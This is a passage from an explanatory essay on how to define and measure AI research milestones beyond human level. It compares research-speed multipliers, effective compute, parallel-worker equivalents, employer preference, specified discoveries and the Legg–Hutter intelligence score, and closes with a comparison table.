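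Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five AI researchers about a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, all thinking 30 times as fast. Asked directly, the researchers thought overall progress would speed up by a factor of about 5 on average. When they estimated the sources of the speedup separately, the average was 14.

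A larger problem is that a shortage of computing power could put a multiplier of 100 out of reach for any AI. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an economic formula in which research needs both labour and computing power, and a number *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. If both matter equally and *ρ* is negative, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most

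2^(1/|*ρ*|).

At a *ρ* of −0.4, the limit is about 6 times. Economic estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits of about 2 to 100 times. Across most of that range of *ρ*, even a perfect researcher would miss the milestone.

The formula treats better thinking as extra labour, so the limit may not apply to research taste. But the milestone still describes a company more than an AI, because more copies of the AI or more chips can also speed up research.

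### Effective compute

Davidson and Houlden measure progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Each tenfold increase equals roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. They estimate a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will compress at least three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it will compress ten.

Effective compute can also measure AIs above the human level. But checking that an AI has a million times the effective compute of an older one would require training an AI by the old method with a million times as much computation. Forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller comparisons instead.

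Effective compute also doesn't specify how much of the improvement is in the number of AIs, their speed or their skill. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a millionfold increase turns 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million AIs that think four times as fast and are almost three top-to-median gaps better. A company could choose more copies and less skill, or the reverse.

Their example relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute provides three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from the 2,000th best in a profession to the 100th. For an AI already better than everyone, a 20-fold improvement would make it as good as the best person on 20 Earths.

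Greenblatt prefers standard deviations to ranks above the human level because he thinks ranks make progress there look too slow. He expects that the best Go program people could build today would easily beat the best player on a billion Earths. In this version, each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations.

Both versions allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute separates the top researcher from a SIAR:

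| Method | Size of one gap | Gain from ten times the effective compute | Effective compute needed for two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | 3.7 times the taste | 1.8 times the taste | 38,000 times |
| Rank | 1,000-fold improvement | 20-fold improvement | 41,000 times |
| Standard deviations | 3 | 1.2 | 100,000 times |

The gap of 1,000 ranks comes from Davidson and Houlden's guess that the median researcher at a leading company is about the 1,000th best in the world. The gap of 3 standard deviations is Greenblatt's figure for a field of 2 million people.

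The three results agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 comes partly from exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase, a SIAR would need a million times the top researcher's effective compute, and at 6 it would need only ten times. Greenblatt's versions also include extra copies and speed, which the December definition of a SIAR doesn't require.

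He also suggests using the gap as a unit. If AIs take two years to get from the median researcher to the best few, another five years of progress at that pace would carry them 2.5 gaps further, past the level of a SIAR. But if AI help had tripled the pace while they crossed the first gap in a single year, the gap would equal three years of normal progress, and five more years of normal progress would cover only 1.7 gaps.

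### Parallel workers

Davidson and Houlden compare different kinds of software improvement by converting them all into numbers of workers. Software "doubles" when a company can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips. If an AI becomes smarter instead, they ask how many extra copies would have sped up research by the same amount.

Converting effective training compute into an equivalent number of copies involves a lot of guesswork. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that training an AI with twice the effective compute is worth as much as doubling the number of copies about 1.7 times, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5 times. Davidson and Houlden use 2.

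The AI Futures Project objects that the number of parallel workers is "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". Measurements in this unit are sensitive to how much extra workers speed up progress. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, doubling the number of workers speeds up software progress only 1.23 times, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and computing power is limited. If a SIAR's better taste makes progress 14 times as fast as a SAR's, one SIAR is then worth about 6,600 SARs. If doubling the workforce sped up progress 1.15 times instead, the same improvement in taste would make one SIAR worth more than 500,000 SARs, about 80 times as many.

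One advantage of defining a milestone by the number of workers is that a company can count its copies of an AI, whereas it has to estimate their research taste. Counting copies is most useful when progress comes mainly from running the same AI more cheaply, but the AI Futures Project expects a rapid takeoff to come mainly from better taste.

### An employer's preference

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described a SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. That choice depends on skill, speed, cost and shared blind spots, and nobody has to quantify research taste. The description is also stricter than the December 2025 definition, which uses the best researcher at the company.

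No employer faces this choice, because a company can use people and AIs together. The test also doesn't set a milestone above a SAR. A company that prefers a SAR to the best human team will also prefer a SIAR, so its preference doesn't show which of the two it has.

Asking the company to choose between a SIAR and a SAR would solve this. The December model implies that, for a company limited only by experiments, having the SIAR instead of the SAR is worth nearly 60 times as many chips. If so, the company should be willing to give up about 98% of its chips to keep the SIAR. But the test works only once both AIs exist, so it can't help anyone picture a SIAR in advance.

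METR (2026) has proposed a similar comparison in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people are better value than AIs. METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If AIs were better value up to $50,000 and people beyond that, the horizon would be $50,000. Once AIs are better value at every budget, the horizon is infinite and can't measure further progress.

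Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter standard for ASI, which they call "human obsolescence". An AI meets it if adding a large group of people makes practically no difference to the results. Genewein and colleagues chose the comparison with expert groups instead, partly because people would still have to direct such an AI towards work they find useful. Human obsolescence is probably a higher bar than a SAR, since people might still improve a SAR's work, but it has no level above it either.

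The simpler timelines model published by METR tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their labour achieves 100 times as much at 99% automation and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%. This scale has no upper limit, but it measures how few tasks are left to people, not how well the AI does the tasks it has taken over.

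### Specified discoveries

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of human-level general intelligence: train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *From AGI to ASI* uses general relativity as an example of creativity that invents new concepts instead of combining existing ones.

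The result would be easy to recognise but might be hard to interpret. An AI might fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern AIs learn from. It might succeed because a modern editor's footnote had slipped into the training data. It would also have a head start, because by 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and predicted that gravity bends light.

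Repeating a discovery that a person has already made wouldn't show that an AI was better than the best human. Evaluators could go further by measuring how much computing an AI uses to make the discovery. For AI research, they might train AIs only on what people knew in 2016 and measure how many chip-days of experiments each needed to come up with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. If one AI needed 1,400 chip-days and another 100, the second would be 14 times as good on that problem. One discovery would still be a very small sample of research taste.

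A milestone could instead be a problem that nobody has solved, but then its difficulty is unknown. AI has already proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a previously open problem about the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. In the same month, Lifland and colleagues still expected a SAR to be some time away, probably in 2027. An AI can solve a problem that no person had solved and still be no better than people at choosing AI experiments.

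Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require real intelligence, an AI passes it, and people decide that it didn't require intelligence after all. After computers learned to play chess, for example, people dismissed their success as mere searching through moves. The dismissal is sometimes unfair, but some tests do have easier solutions than their designers expected. Setting a milestone by naming a discovery carries the same risk, because there may be an easier way to make the discovery than expected.

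### A theoretical scale of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't refer to people at all. It averages an AI's performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

Here *V* is the AI's expected performance on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

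The scale extends to a theoretical maximum, an ideal agent called AIXI. But nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for finding the shortest program. Nobody can run AIXI either, though real AIs can approximate it.

Genewein and colleagues use the scale only as loose support for the idea that intelligence is a continuum, and they don't set a score for AGI or ASI. They also note that a specialised AI can beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. This makes the scale a poor fit for a SIAR, because an AI could be brilliant at AI research but unremarkable on average across all possible tasks, most of which nobody would care about. Restricting the average to tasks that interest people would help, but someone would have to choose them.

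### How the options compare

| Milestone | Can anyone measure it today? | Does it extend above humans? | Does it depend on a human population? | Does it feed a forecast directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the top-to-median gap | The gap, roughly; not an AI two gaps above the top | Yes, if the scale still holds there | Yes, a company's researchers | Yes, once converted into taste |
| Outperforming all humans | On some tasks | No | Yes | No |
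| Research speed | Roughly | Yes, but computing power may cap it | Only through the baseline workforce | Yes |
| Effective compute | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parallel workers | Copies yes, skill only by conversion | Yes | Partly, through the conversion | Yes |
| Employer's preference | Only by asking | No | Yes, the best researchers | Only the date of a SAR |
| Specified discoveries | Yes, for past discoveries | Only with unsolved problems or a cost limit | No | No |
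| Legg and Hutter's score | No | Yes | No | No |

Effective compute does best on these four questions, but it measures what goes into an AI, not how good the AI is at research. Davidson, Houlden and Greenblatt convert one to the other using ranks within a profession, exam scores and the gap between median and top researchers. A forecaster who chooses effective compute to avoid comparisons with people therefore still needs those comparisons to explain what a millionfold increase would mean for research.
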